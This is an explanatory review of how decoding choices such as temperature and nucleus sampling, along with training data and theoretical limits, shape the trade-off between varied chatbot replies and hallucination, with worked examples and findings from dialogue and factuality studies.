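# Balancing diversity and consistency in dialogue responses to limit hallucination

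## What variety, consistency and hallucination mean in dialogue

A chatbot hallucinates when its reply contains a plausible statement that is false or unsupported by any information available to the model. Examples are an invented date in an answer about history and a hotel address that isn't in the booking database. Developers want fewer hallucinations, but they also want varied replies, because a chatbot with a handful of safe answers is dull and gives people little information. These two aims seem to conflict because each added detail may be wrong, and the randomness that keeps a chatbot from repeating itself can also lead it to choose a wrong word.

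How much variety and consistency conflict in dialogue depends a good deal on what the two words mean, and researchers use each in several senses.

### How a language model builds a reply

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it takes in the whole text so far (the conversation, the user's latest message, and whatever part of the reply already exists) and computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. That vocabulary holds roughly ten thousand to a hundred thousand tokens, according to Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*. A function called softmax turns the scores $z$ into probabilities:

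$$p(v) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

A decoding procedure then picks one token, adds it to the text, and the cycle starts again. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it:

$$P(w_1,\dots,w_T) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

Each token becomes part of the context for the next, so an early error affects everything after it. The probabilities measure only how typical a continuation is of the model's training text. Aboulalaâ stresses that no term in the training objective refers to the world. Typical statements are often true because people often write true things, but nothing in the mechanism guarantees that they are.

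The simplest decoding method is greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at every step. Beam search keeps a fixed number of the most probable partial replies, extends each by one token, and again keeps only the most probable. Both methods aim for high probability, which is a poor target for open-ended text. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) gave the model GPT-2 Large an opening about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. Beam search with 32 candidates soon got stuck repeating the name of a Mexican university. They also found that a phrase becomes more probable each time it recurs, so repetition makes further repetition more likely. Aboulalaâ reports that by 2026 developers of conversational systems had largely abandoned beam search, though it remains common in dialogue research.

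The alternative, sampling, draws each token at random in proportion to its probability. On the unicorn prompt, pure sampling produced gibberish about "Bolivian Cavalleros". Holtzman and colleagues attribute this to the tail of the distribution, tens of thousands of tokens that are each very improbable but whose probabilities add up. If the tail holds 3% of the probability at each step, a 500-token reply will contain at least one tail token with probability $1 - 0.97^{500}$, or practically 1.

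Developers therefore reshape the distribution before the draw:

- **Temperature** divides every logit by a number $T$, which amounts to raising each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling so that they sum to one. Values below 1 sharpen the distribution and values above 1 flatten it. As $T$ approaches zero, sampling turns into greedy decoding.
- **Top-k sampling** keeps the $k$ most probable tokens, discards the rest and rescales.
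- **Nucleus sampling**, or top-p, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$, typically 0.9 to 0.95.

Holtzman and colleagues introduced nucleus sampling, which varies the number of candidate tokens from one position to the next, because no single $k$ suits every position. A large $k$ lets in nonsense after "The capital of France is", where one or two tokens carry nearly all the probability. But hundreds of tokens are reasonable after "The story begins with", and a small $k$ excludes most of them.

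### The same randomness at two positions

*Elastic Weight Removal for Faithful and Abstractive Dialogue Generation* (2023) includes an example in which someone asks when the Flash, the comic-book superhero, first appeared. The answer is October 1956, in the fourth issue of *Showcase*. Suppose a model has written "He first appeared in" and assigns a probability of 0.60 to October as the next word, with the rest divided among three wrong months. Temperature changes these probabilities as follows.

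| Month | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October (right) | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| November | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| September | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| December | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.13 |

At $T = 0.5$ the exponent $1/T$ is 2, so the four probabilities are squared to 0.36, 0.04, 0.0144 and 0.0064. Dividing by their sum, 0.4208, gives October a probability of 0.86. The chatbot then gives a wrong month in about one reply in seven, compared with two in five at $T = 1$ and slightly more than half at $T = 1.5$. Truncation also helps somewhat. Top-k with $k = 2$ keeps only October and November, which raises October from 0.60 to 0.75. Nucleus sampling with $p = 0.9$ keeps three months, because the first two total only 0.80, and raises October to 0.65.

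Greedy decoding gives October every time only because October is the most probable answer. If October and November swapped probabilities, greedy decoding would give the wrong month in every reply, while sampling at $T = 1$ would still give the right one in a fifth of them. Lowering the temperature makes the model's most probable answer more frequent, whether or not it is correct.

A few tokens earlier, at the start of the reply, the model could open with "He first appeared in", "His first appearance was in", "He made his debut in" or "Readers first met him in". If these openings have the same four probabilities (an opening is several tokens long, but the arithmetic is the same), then at $T = 1.5$ the probability of the most likely one drops to 0.48 and the other three share the rest. All four lead up to the same month, so the added randomness varies the wording without making the reply less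 accurate.

A spread-out next-token distribution can mean that there are many good ways to phrase something or that the model is uncertain about a fact. Using one temperature for the whole reply treats both cases alike. Nucleus sampling adapts to the shape of the distribution, but that shape does not show which case produced it.

Developers can no longer adjust these settings on the largest commercial models, whose makers now choose them. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* instructs developers to remove temperature and top-p unless they set the model's reasoning effort to "none", an option that GPT-6 Astra lacks. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to omit temperature, top-p and top-k, and Gemini 3.6 Flash ignores custom values for them, according to Google's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* documentation. Experiments that vary the temperature therefore apply most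 directly to models that still expose it, including any that researchers run on their own machines.

### Knowledge-grounded dialogue

Much of the research on this problem studies knowledge-grounded dialogue, in which the model receives a source text or a set of facts to base its reply on, along with the conversation. *A Factuality and Diversity Reconciled Decoding Method for Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue Generation* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) defines the task as producing each token $y_t$ of the reply from $p(y_t \mid x, k, y_{<t})$, where the context $x$ combines an instruction, the earlier turns and the user's latest message, and $k$ is the relevant knowledge. Everything said above about decoding still applies, because the source text only changes the probabilities, ideally by raising the probability of "October" close to 1.

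The standard dataset is *Wizard of Wikipedia* (Dinan, Roller and colleagues, 2018). Crowdworkers talked in pairs, one playing a curious "apprentice" and the other a knowledgeable "wizard". At each turn, a search system showed the wizard the opening of the Wikipedia article on the chosen topic, plus the first paragraphs of seven articles for each of the last two turns. The wizard selected the sentence most relevant to the reply, or "no sentence used", and then wrote the reply. The dataset contains 22,311 conversations with 201,999 turns, on 1,365 topics such as Gouda cheese and Arnold Schwarzenegger. A model then takes the wizard's place, and researchers report its results separately for topics that also occur in the training conversations ("seen") and for 58 topics that do not ("unseen").

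The wizards' instructions already contain the conflict between variety and accuracy. Dinan and colleagues told wizards to draw on a Wikipedia sentence without simply repeating it, and to present the knowledge in a fun and engaging way. The wizards mixed facts with personal feelings, so the replies that models learn from contain material that no Wikipedia sentence supports.

*Elastic Weight Removal* uses the Flash to illustrate how a chatbot should reply from a source text. The source gives the character's first appearance as "Showcase" #4 (October 1956). A reply that gives November is wrong, and one that lifts the source's words is correct but merely copied. "His first appearance was in Showcase #4 in October 1956" is the only one of the three replies that is both correct and in the chatbot's own words.

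### Kinds of hallucination

The most common classification of hallucinations comes from work on tasks with a source text. In *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022) call a hallucination intrinsic if it contradicts the source, and extrinsic if the source neither supports nor contradicts it. In one of their dialogue examples, the chatbot's data list a hotel called the Pickwick with a moderate price range. A reply that puts the hotel in a high price range is an intrinsic hallucination, while one that places it in San Diego is extrinsic because the data contain no location.

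Extrinsic hallucinations can be true. In another example from Ji and colleagues, a speaker asks the chatbot for its favourite tennis player, and the source lists the members of the "Big Four". The reply "I like Roger Nadal the most!" combines the names of two real players and is an intrinsic hallucination. The reply "I like Djokovic", followed by the remark that he has played among the world's top ten, counts as extrinsic, even though the remark is true and arguably makes for better conversation. Ji and colleagues grant that such additions can make a text more informative. They note that people tolerate hallucination more in dialogue than in summaries, because a chatbot also has to keep its partner interested.

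Once chatbots began answering without any source text, researchers began using the terms differently. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) defines an extrinsic hallucination as text that disagrees with the training data and that the input can neither support nor refute. A true fact from the training data that the input leaves out meets only the second condition. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) uses "extrinsic" for a failure to recall knowledge that the model supposedly has. *HalluLens* (2025), a benchmark, separates factual accuracy from hallucination and criticizes earlier classifications for mixing the two. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) makes the same separation. Checking factual accuracy requires an outside authority, while checking for hallucination in this narrow sense requires comparing the reply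 with the evidence the model should have used.

The narrow sense of hallucination is tidier, but it leaves out much of what worries users, who mind a false date whether or not it contradicts a document. It is therefore safer to keep the broad sense, which covers anything false or unsupported, and to specify in each case whether the failure is one of faithfulness or factuality. Faithfulness is agreement with the source text the model received, while factuality is agreement with the world, whatever the source text contains. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) describes a finer division of faithfulness failures, by whether the reply departs from the user's instruction, the context, or its own logic.

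Yang and colleagues define faithfulness and factuality formally. A reply $y$ is faithful to the external knowledge $K$ if some non-empty part of $K$ entails it, meaning that $y$ cannot be false while that part is true. It is factual if some part of world knowledge $K_w$ entails it. They state as a theorem that every faithful reply is factual, but this follows only if $K$ lies inside $K_w$, that is, if the source is true. In an example from *The Map of Misbelief*, the context wrongly dates Google's founding to 2001. A model that repeated this date would be faithful but wrong. The model instead answers 1998, which is correct but unfaithful to the context. The gap between faithfulness and factuality is probably small when the source is Wikipedia. It matters more for a chatbot that answers from customer reviews, as in one of the datasets used in *Elastic Weight Removal for Faithful and Abstractive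 Dialogue Generation*.

Requiring the source to entail every response also rules out opinions and questions, because a source cannot entail "I love his costume" or "Do you read comics?". Annotators marked personal opinions as hallucinations in the labels that *Elastic Weight Removal* takes from FaithDial, a corrected version of part of Wizard of Wikipedia, so a chatbot can lose points for giving an opinion.

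### What "consistent" and "varied" refer to

"Consistent" can mean faithful or factual. It can also mean that a reply agrees with the chatbot's earlier statements and assigned persona (consistency across turns), or that repeated answers to the same prompt say the same thing (agreement across samples). In the Flash example, a chatbot that answers "November 1956" in twenty fresh conversations has perfect agreement across samples, but every answer is wrong. If it says November in its second turn and repeats it in its ninth, it is consistent across turns but still wrong. If it switches to October in the ninth turn, it becomes less consistent across turns but more accurate. Reporting that a method "improves consistency" therefore doesn't, by itself, tell readers whether it reduces errors.

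Variety similarly divides into variety of wording and variety of content. Variety of wording means different phrasings of the same content, such as "He made his debut in October 1956" and "He first appeared in October 1956". Variety of content means replies that say or ask different things. One reply might give the date, another might name the comic series, and another might ask whether the user has read it. These replies can differ without error because several true things are worth saying and a question makes no claim. But the debut month has only one right answer, so if replies give different months, at least one is wrong.

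Variety can also be measured across prompts or across samples. Variety across prompts means that different questions get different answers, and giving a generic reply such as "I don't know" to every question destroys it. Variety across samples means that the same question gets different answers when someone asks it again. Greedy decoding has no variety across samples but can have plenty across prompts. Low variety of content across samples is the same thing as high agreement across them. Wording can vary even when the replies agree completely, as when twenty replies all give October as the answer but each phrases it differently.

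### How researchers measure them

The most common measure of variety is distinct-n, the number of different n-word sequences in a set of replies divided by the total number of such sequences. It is easy to compute and reproduce, but it ignores meaning. For example, "He first appeared in October 1956" and "He first appeared in November 1956" each have five two-word sequences, and seven of the ten are different, so distinct-2 is 0.70. Replacing the second reply with "His debut came in October 1956" raises distinct-2 to 0.80, even though the two replies now agree on the date. Distinct-n also tends to fall as replies get longer, because common words recur, and its meaning depends on whether researchers pool replies to many prompts or many replies to one prompt. Related measures, such as the entropy of word sequences that Yang and colleagues also report, ignore meaning too.

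Embedding distance is meant to measure differences in meaning. A separate model maps each reply to a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings land close together, and the researcher averages the distances between pairs of replies. This handles paraphrase better, since "made his debut" and "first appeared" come out close. But two sentences that are identical except that one says "October 1956" and the other "November 1956" usually come out close too, even though a small detail like this often determines whether a reply is a hallucination.

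Researchers commonly measure faithfulness with a trained critic, a classifier that predicts whether the source supports the reply. Because the critic compares the reply only with the source, it cannot detect errors that also appear in the source, contradictions of earlier turns, or disagreement among sampled replies. It also misclassifies some replies.

Results from Yang and colleagues show that a reply's support and its truth can differ widely. They ran LLaMA2-chat-7B, an open-weight chatbot from Meta, on the seen topics of Wizard of Wikipedia and scored its replies with a critic and a separate factuality measure. Switching from greedy decoding to beam search raised the critic score from 31.5 to 42.8, but the factuality score only from 87.0 to 87.5. Much of the content that lowered the critic score of the greedy replies was therefore probably true or not a factual claim.

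A critic also scores copied text as fully supported. To detect copying, *Elastic Weight Removal* reports density, the average length of the passages that a reply copies from its source. Its critic score counts unsupported replies, so lower is better, whereas higher is better in the score that Yang and colleagues report. In the paper's tests on Wizard of Wikipedia, a reward-based training method called Quark lowered the critic score of the language model Flan-T5 from 24.3 to 7.9, but density rose from 12.4 to 18.6. This rise suggests that some of the improvement in critic score came from copying.

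Researchers disagree about how variety and accuracy are related. The simplest view is that variety reduces accuracy, so developers must trade one against the other. Some theorists go further and derive this trade-off as a mathematical limit on any system that learns a language from examples. Others attribute the conflict to training data and rewards, which would mean that developers could in principle fix it. Researchers who work on decoding argue that better word-by-word selection can deliver both variety and accuracy. Some see variety as a tool, because disagreement among several answers helps to catch hallucinations, while others would keep the facts fixed and vary only the wording. These views differ most on whether narrower replies contain fewer errors and whether consistency over a conversation prevents errors or spreads them.

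## The view that variety costs accuracy

On the simplest view, making replies more varied also makes more of them false, because a reply that says little contains few claims that could be wrong. This view grew out of practical experience with chatbots whose replies were much too safe.

### Generic replies and the attempt to avoid them

In the mid-2010s researchers began training neural networks to predict the next line of a conversation from the previous one, and the networks mostly produced stock phrases. Li, Galley and colleagues (2015) give examples in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models* from a model they trained on 20 million pairs of film subtitle lines. The model's top reply to both "What is your name?" and "How old are you?" was "I don't know". Specific replies such as "My name is Robert", "Twenty-five" and "Eight" ranked lower.

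The phrase "I don't know" occurs in 0.45% of the sentences in that training data, which is a lot for a single phrase. Specific replies are also at a disadvantage because, as *Teaching Machines to Converse* (2020) explains, they differ from one another and split their probability, while dull replies are much alike. Suppose that 10% of people answer a question about their age with "I don't know" and the other 90% name an age, spread evenly over sixty ages. Each age then has a probability of only 1.5%, so "I don't know" is the most probable single reply.

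Li and colleagues changed the rule for choosing a reply. The usual rule takes the reply $T$ with the highest probability given the message $S$. Their alternative, maximum mutual information, also subtracts a penalty for replies that are probable whatever the message:

$$\hat{T} = \arg\max_T \{\log p(T \mid S) - \lambda \log p(T)\}$$

The number $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. When it is 1, the score is the logarithm of the ratio $p(T \mid S)/p(T)$. In the example, if "I don't know" makes up 0.45% of all replies, its ratio is 0.10/0.0045, or about 22. An age that makes up 0.01% of all replies has a ratio of 0.015/0.0001, or 150, so it scores higher.

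But every one of the sixty ages has the same ratio of 150, and nothing in the formula favours a true one. Bayes' theorem turns the rule into an equivalent form that makes this easier to see:

$$\hat{T} = \arg\max_T \{(1-\lambda)\log p(T \mid S) + \lambda \log p(S \mid T)\}$$

The second term rewards replies that help one guess the message. "Twenty-five" and "Eight" both strongly suggest a question about age. The rule therefore favors replies that make a checkable claim over replies that don't, but which claim the chatbot makes still depends on the probabilities the model already had. Every specific age it could give is false, because a chatbot has no age.

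Li and colleagues left the training unchanged and applied the rule only when choosing replies. The first form tended to select ungrammatical text because it also penalised fluent sentences for being probable, so they limited the penalty to the opening words. For the second form, they generated a long list of candidates and reranked it. On Twitter conversations, this raised distinct-2 from 0.107 to 0.270 and BLEU, a measure of word overlap with human replies, from 4.31 to 5.22. Neither score depends on whether a name or an age in a reply is true.

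*Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (2020), the paper that introduced the chatbot Meena, describes a similar trade-off in terms of temperature. High temperatures favour rare words that fit the context, such as names, but may also give wrong words too much probability. Low temperatures favour common words, which are safer but less specific. Of the ten best beam-search replies to the paper's test question, "Why do you like the ocean?", seven are versions of "I don't like the ocean, I love it" and three are "Why don't you like the ocean?"

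The sampled replies are much livelier. In one, the speaker moved to Hawaii a year ago and is studying marine biology in college. In another, the speaker lives in California and visits the ocean almost every weekend, and in a third, the speaker was born in the desert. Meena is a chatbot, so these details are all hallucinations, and they account for much of the variety.

### Why variety adds errors

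Sampling causes errors directly, by drawing less probable words, such as a wrong month in the Flash example. Specific replies add errors in another way, because each further detail is another chance to be wrong. If a reply contains $n$ details, each right with probability $q$, and the errors are independent, then all of them are right with probability $q^n$. With the probability of the right month in the Flash example as $q$, this gives:

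| Temperature | One detail right | Three details all right | Ten details all right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.22 | 0.006 |
| 1.5 | 0.48 | 0.11 | 0.0006 |

(These figures use unrounded values of $q$.) The number of details can matter more than the temperature. A reply with one detail at a temperature of 1.5 is fully correct about half the time, but a reply with ten details at 0.5 is fully correct only about a fifth of the time.

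This arithmetic assumes that the tenth detail is as reliable as the first, which is probably too optimistic. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people at lengths from 100 to 500 words. They used greedy decoding, so random draws played no part. They split each biography into single facts and checked these against Wikipedia and, where that failed, Google Search. The share of supported facts fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 90.5% at 500. In descriptions of things other than people, it fell from 98.1% to 96.9%. The exact percentages are uncertain because the automatic checker agreed with human annotators on only 89% of facts, but its mistakes could have produced the trend by themselves only if they became more common as replies got longer.

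Zhao and colleagues tested three explanations. The first was that early errors cause later ones. They put a false fact into the first sentence of each biography, such as a wrong date of birth for Harrison Ford, and had GPT-4o continue from there. The share of supported facts in the remaining sentences hardly changed (91.2%, against 90.8% with the original opening). An error made the next fact slightly more likely to be wrong, with a correlation of about 0.1, but had no detectable effect further on, so errors in texts like these can be treated as roughly independent. The length of the preceding text did not lower accuracy either. The results supported the third explanation, that the model uses up its more reliable knowledge of a topic and then turns to less certain details. Accuracy fell more when GPT-4o kept writing about one topic than when it covered several.

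If that is right, how much accuracy a specific reply loses depends on which details it includes. *Factuality on Demand* (2026) describes a model trained to meet a requested level of accuracy. The researchers made the training examples by removing just enough low-confidence content from replies to reach that level. Stricter requests produced replies with fewer facts, which is consistent with the view. At any level of accuracy, however, the trained model's replies contained more facts than those of the baseline methods. When complete accuracy was requested, 23.6% of the model's replies contained only verified facts, while the baselines produced no such replies.

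The method in *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (2025) makes uncertain claims vaguer instead of deleting them. For a claim about the Flash, it might replace "October 1956" with "the 1950s". On two sets of factual questions, this method also made answers more factual by making them less specific. Both papers suggest that developers can improve this trade-off without eliminating it.

### The Neural Path Hunter audit

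The most direct evidence on dialogue is several years old. In *Neural Path Hunter*, Dziri, Madotto and colleagues (2021) trained a GPT-2 model on OpenDialKG, a dataset of conversations about films, music, sport and books. The model received the conversation and facts from a knowledge graph, a database of linked items such as "*Charlie and the Chocolate Factory*, written by, Roald Dahl". They collected 300 replies with each of five decoding methods. Three annotators judged by majority vote whether each reply contained a hallucination and, if it did not, whether it was faithful to the facts or generic.

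| Decoding method | Hallucinated | Faithful | Generic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 21.3% | 69.0% | 9.7% |
| Beam search | 25.7% | 68.0% | 6.3% |
| Nucleus, p = 0.9 | 31.7% | 64.7% | 3.7% |
| Nucleus, p = 0.5 | 33.0% | 59.9% | 7.0% |
| Top-k, k = 20 | 40.3% | 55.0% | 4.7% |

Dziri and colleagues suggested that when the model has the relevant facts, it often gives the correct reply the highest probability, and that sampling therefore makes hallucination more likely. They also concluded that more diverse replies, meaning less generic ones, contain more hallucinations.

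The figures support the first conclusion fairly well. Top-k sampling produced almost twice as many hallucinated replies as greedy decoding. With 300 replies for each method, the gap is much too large to be chance. Some of the extra hallucinations could have been harmless, since a true statement from outside the supplied facts counted as an extrinsic hallucination. But the share of replies with an intrinsic hallucination, in which the model combined the supplied facts wrongly, also rose, from 3.7% with greedy decoding to 12% with top-k.

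The link with variety is weaker. Nucleus sampling hallucinated slightly more with $p = 0.5$ than with $p = 0.9$, even though the lower setting keeps fewer candidate words and gave nearly twice as many generic replies. Beam search also did slightly worse than greedy decoding, although it searches more thoroughly for a highly probable reply. With samples of this size, a difference of less than about seven percentage points could easily be chance, so neither result shows that narrower decoding does harm. But they make it hard to conclude from the table that hallucination rises steadily with variety. Across the five methods, the correlation between the generic share and the hallucinated share is −0.72, but it shrinks to −0.36 without greedy decoding, and five methods are very few.

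Randomness also can't explain why 21% of greedy replies contained hallucinations, half the rate for top-k. The training data may be part of the cause. In OpenDialKG, 55% of the human replies mention names or titles that neither the conversation nor the neighbouring facts in the graph support.

Dziri and colleagues left the decoding unchanged and corrected replies afterwards. A classifier flags names and titles that seem unsupported, and a retrieval component replaces each one with an item from the part of the knowledge graph nearest the topic. In one case, GPT-2 attributed *The Time Machine* and *The Invisible Man* to Roald Dahl, and the system replaced them with *The BFG* and *Charlie and the Chocolate Factory*. The corrected reply names as many books as the original, which is some evidence against a strict version of the view that variety costs accuracy.

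The method often failed, however. Among 200 GPT-2 replies that the classifier had flagged, annotators found hallucinations in 97.5% before the repair and 56.5% afterwards. One repaired reply about the footballer Wayne Rooney stated that he was "married to United Kingdom". The method sometimes missed the false name, and sometimes the right replacement was not in the part of the graph that it searched.

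### How much temperature matters in current models

GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, and newer experiments give a different picture of how much harm random draws do.

Fastowski, Prenkaj and Kasneci (2025) report the largest effect in *From Confidence to Collapse in LLM Factual Robustness*. They tested five models, including two small Llama models and GPT-4o-mini, without any source text. For each model and dataset, they picked 1,000 factual questions that the model answered correctly at temperature zero, then asked each question ten times at every temperature setting from 0.2 to 2.0. Accuracy fell steadily as temperature rose in all five models, in some cases by more than 60% for the small Llama models. GPT-4o-mini and a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters held up better. People's names held up less well than numbers, perhaps because a name usually takes more tokens and each token is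 another chance to sample a wrong one.

Users would probably see a smaller effect. Temperatures near 2 are well above the usual range, which *Evaluation of Contextual Understanding in Large Language Models* (2026) puts at 0 to 1. The question set also included only questions the model answered correctly at temperature zero, so accuracy could only go down. It left out questions on which the model's most probable answer is wrong, where sampling occasionally produces the right one.

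Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Blind Men and the Elephant*, kept such questions in, testing four open-weight models with 31 to 120 billion parameters on 1,094 questions about obscure facts on which published sources disagree. A reply failed if it gave none of the accepted answers or included an incorrect one. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 reduced the failure rate by 0.4 to 1.4 percentage points in three models and raised it by 0.9 points in the fourth, Gemma-4-31B. Failure rates at temperature 0 were still between 23% and 30%. Model size made far more difference. Within the Qwen3.5 family, the failure rate fell from 81% with 2 billion parameters to 8.5% with 397 billion.

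Other tests within the usual temperature range mostly gave similar results. *EpiQAL* (2026), a benchmark of epidemiology questions, compared twelve models at temperatures 0 and 0.3, and the average change was below one percentage point. In *Evaluation of Contextual Understanding in Large Language Models*, most models' scores for similarity to a reference answer stayed within 0.01 to 0.02 between temperatures 0 and 1. The exception was Falcon-7B, whose score on one dataset dropped from 0.60 to 0.47.

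The Flash example suggests why the effects are so small. Suppose a better model gives October a probability of 0.99 instead of 0.60. It gives a wrong month once in a hundred replies at a temperature of 1 and almost never at 0.5, so lowering the temperature can prevent at most one error per hundred replies. If the model instead gives November a probability of 0.99, it will be wrong nearly every time at either temperature.

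Larger models seem to have more concentrated probabilities. In *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025), researchers asked models each question from standard multiple-choice tests ten times. At their best temperature, small models answered between 53% and 79% of the questions consistently, compared with 96% to 99% for medium-sized models.

Across model families, though, size is a poor guide to how much temperature affects accuracy. Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, tested 35 open-weight models on questions about long documents, at four temperatures with eight runs each. With documents totalling 32,000 tokens, the median gap in accuracy between a model's best and worst temperatures was about 2 percentage points. The gap was 8.8 points for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, 7.9 for one with 405 billion, and 1.3 for a Qwen model with 235 billion.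 Fastowski and colleagues likewise found a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters more robust than a Llama model with 8 billion. How a model is trained probably matters at least as much as its size.

Roig also asked models about things that the documents never mention, so any specific answer was an invention. In 53% of 90 combinations of model, document length and hardware, a temperature above zero gave the fewest inventions. This doesn't support Roig's inference that the common advice to set the temperature to zero can increase hallucination for most models. Three of the four temperatures tested were above zero, so if temperature made no difference, one of those three would be best about 75% of the time. Zero was best more often than chance would predict. The better argument against temperature zero is that it makes models more prone to the endless repetition that Holtzman and colleagues saw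 in GPT-2. Roig found such runaway replies up to 48 times as often at temperature 0 as at 1, mainly with very long documents.

Results on other kinds of task are mixed:

- In *Can Hallucinations Help?* (2025), descriptions of molecules by Llama-3.1-8B became less factually consistent as the temperature rose from 0.1 to 0.9.
- *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (2026) covers engineering problems, which test more than recall. Ministral-3 dropped from 54% correct at temperature 0 to 42% at 1, while two Gemma 4 models hardly changed, and gpt-oss:20b with reasoning switched on did better at higher temperatures.
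- In *Grounded Optimization* (2026), GPT-4.1-nano rewrote personal documents, and the average number of detected hallucinations fell from 2.48 at temperature 0 to 1.80 at 1. The counts varied so much between documents that this fall may be noise.

Source texts seem to reduce the effect of temperature on accuracy, which matters for knowledge-grounded dialogue. *Graph retrieval augmented large language models* reports tests in which three GPT models diagnosed rare genetic diseases at temperatures from 0 to 1. Giving the models retrieved information cut the variation in accuracy across temperatures by about half on average.

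These small effects are weaker evidence against the view than they first appear. Most of the tests use questions with short, definite answers, and Roig, like Pan and colleagues, measured errors but not variety. A model that gives October a probability of 0.99 makes few extra errors at a temperature of 1 partly because the content of its answers varies so little more. To get replies that assert different things, a developer would need to raise the temperature further or ask for more detail. Fastowski and colleagues found that accuracy falls at higher temperatures, and Zhao and colleagues found that it falls when a model is asked for more detail, even without random sampling.

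## The view that the trade-off is a mathematical limit

Some theorists argue that even the best possible model would face some trade-off between accuracy and variety. They prove that an idealised learner with unlimited computing power and error-free training data cannot always achieve both perfect accuracy and complete variety. Experiments, by contrast, measure how much accuracy particular models lose when their replies become more varied or more detailed, and a better model might lose less.

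### A game of learning from examples

Most of this work uses a game that Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) introduced in *Language Generation in the Limit*. In the game, a language is a set of strings, which for a chatbot can be thought of as the set of all valid statements. Two players know the same, possibly infinite, list of candidate languages $L_1, L_2, L_3, \dots$, each containing infinitely many strings. One player, the adversary, secretly chooses a candidate $K$ as the target and shows its strings one at a time. The adversary may use any order and repeat strings, but must eventually show every string of $K$. After each example, the other player, the generator, outputs a string that the adversary has not yet shown.

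The generator receives no feedback on whether its outputs are correct. In Kleinberg and Mullainathan's terms, it achieves generation in the limit if, after some finite number of steps, all its outputs belong to $K$. Outputs outside $K$ correspond to hallucinations.

The generator can win without working out which candidate is the target. Mark Gold introduced that harder task, called identification in the limit, in 1967. Identification is impossible for most interesting lists, including the regular languages, which are among the simplest that formal grammars produce. But Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that generation is possible for every list.

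At step $t$, their generator discards any of the first $t$ candidates that lack an example shown so far. From the rest, it keeps each candidate that lies entirely inside every surviving candidate before it. The kept candidates form a nested chain, and the generator outputs an unseen string from the last and smallest set. The method works because the adversary eventually shows every string of the target $K$, so the generator eventually discards every candidate listed before $K$ that doesn't contain all of it. From then on, $K$ stays in the chain, and every later set in the chain lies inside it.

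However, the generator never identifies the position of $K$ in the chain, so it has to keep moving down to smaller sets, and its outputs can shrink to a tiny fraction of the valid ones. Kleinberg and Mullainathan compare the early outputs, which range too widely, to hallucination, and the later ones to mode collapse, a severe loss of variety. They left open whether every successful generator must suffer this loss of variety.

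### Integers and powers of two

An example with numbers instead of sentences shows where the difficulty comes from. Let $L_j$ contain the integers from 1 to $j$ and all powers of two, so that $L_7$ is 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 16, 32 and so on. One more candidate, $L_\infty$, contains all positive integers.

Suppose the adversary has shown the numbers 1 to 7. These examples fit both $L_\infty$ and $L_7$. The generator would be right to output 9 if the target is $L_\infty$, but wrong if it is $L_7$. It would be right to output 16 in either case.

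More examples can't show whether the target is $L_\infty$, because any finite set of positive integers has a largest member $m$ and therefore fits $L_m$ as well as $L_\infty$. After the numbers 1 to 1,000, a generator that must never make an error can output only powers of two, starting with 1,024. If the target is $L_\infty$, all 999,000 unseen numbers up to a million are valid, but the generator can safely output only ten of them. Powers of two are much like generic replies in conversation, since they are valid whatever the truth is.

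### Why a generator cannot have both

Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) took up the open question in *On the Limits of Language Generation*. They replaced the adversary with random sampling. The learner receives a training set $S_n$ of $n$ strings, drawn from a distribution that gives every string in $K$ some probability and every other string none. Training produces a generator $G_n$, which is itself a probability distribution over strings. Its support, written $\operatorname{supp}(G_n)$, is the set of strings that it outputs with any probability above zero. They define two requirements as $n$ grows:

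- **Consistency** means that the generator can output nothing invalid: $\Pr[\operatorname{supp}(G_n) \subseteq K \setminus S_n] \to 1$.
- **Breadth** means that it can output everything valid that it hasn't already seen: $\Pr[\operatorname{supp}(G_n) \supseteq K \setminus S_n] \to 1$.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan call this kind of consistency "validity", which is a less confusing term because the property is unrelated to agreement across turns or samples.

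Breadth and validity are each easy to achieve without the other. A generator that can output every possible string, true or false, has breadth. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's method achieves validity, and Kalavasis and colleagues showed that the method's probability of failure falls exponentially as the training set grows.

The main theorem of Kalavasis and colleagues is that no generator in a large class can be both consistent and diverse if the list of candidates is not identifiable in the limit. The class consists of generators for which a computer can decide whether a given string is a possible output. They also proved that this class includes every system that writes one token at a time with a finite amount of computation per token. Current language models are such systems, even when they call other programs.

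Dana Angluin showed in 1980 which lists are identifiable. Roughly, a list is identifiable when every candidate $L$ has a finite "tell-tale" set of strings from $L$ that no smaller candidate inside $L$ also contains. Finite lists always meet this condition, and for identifiable lists a generator can have both validity and breadth. The list of integer sets doesn't meet the condition, because any finite subset of $L_\infty$ also lies inside some $L_m$.

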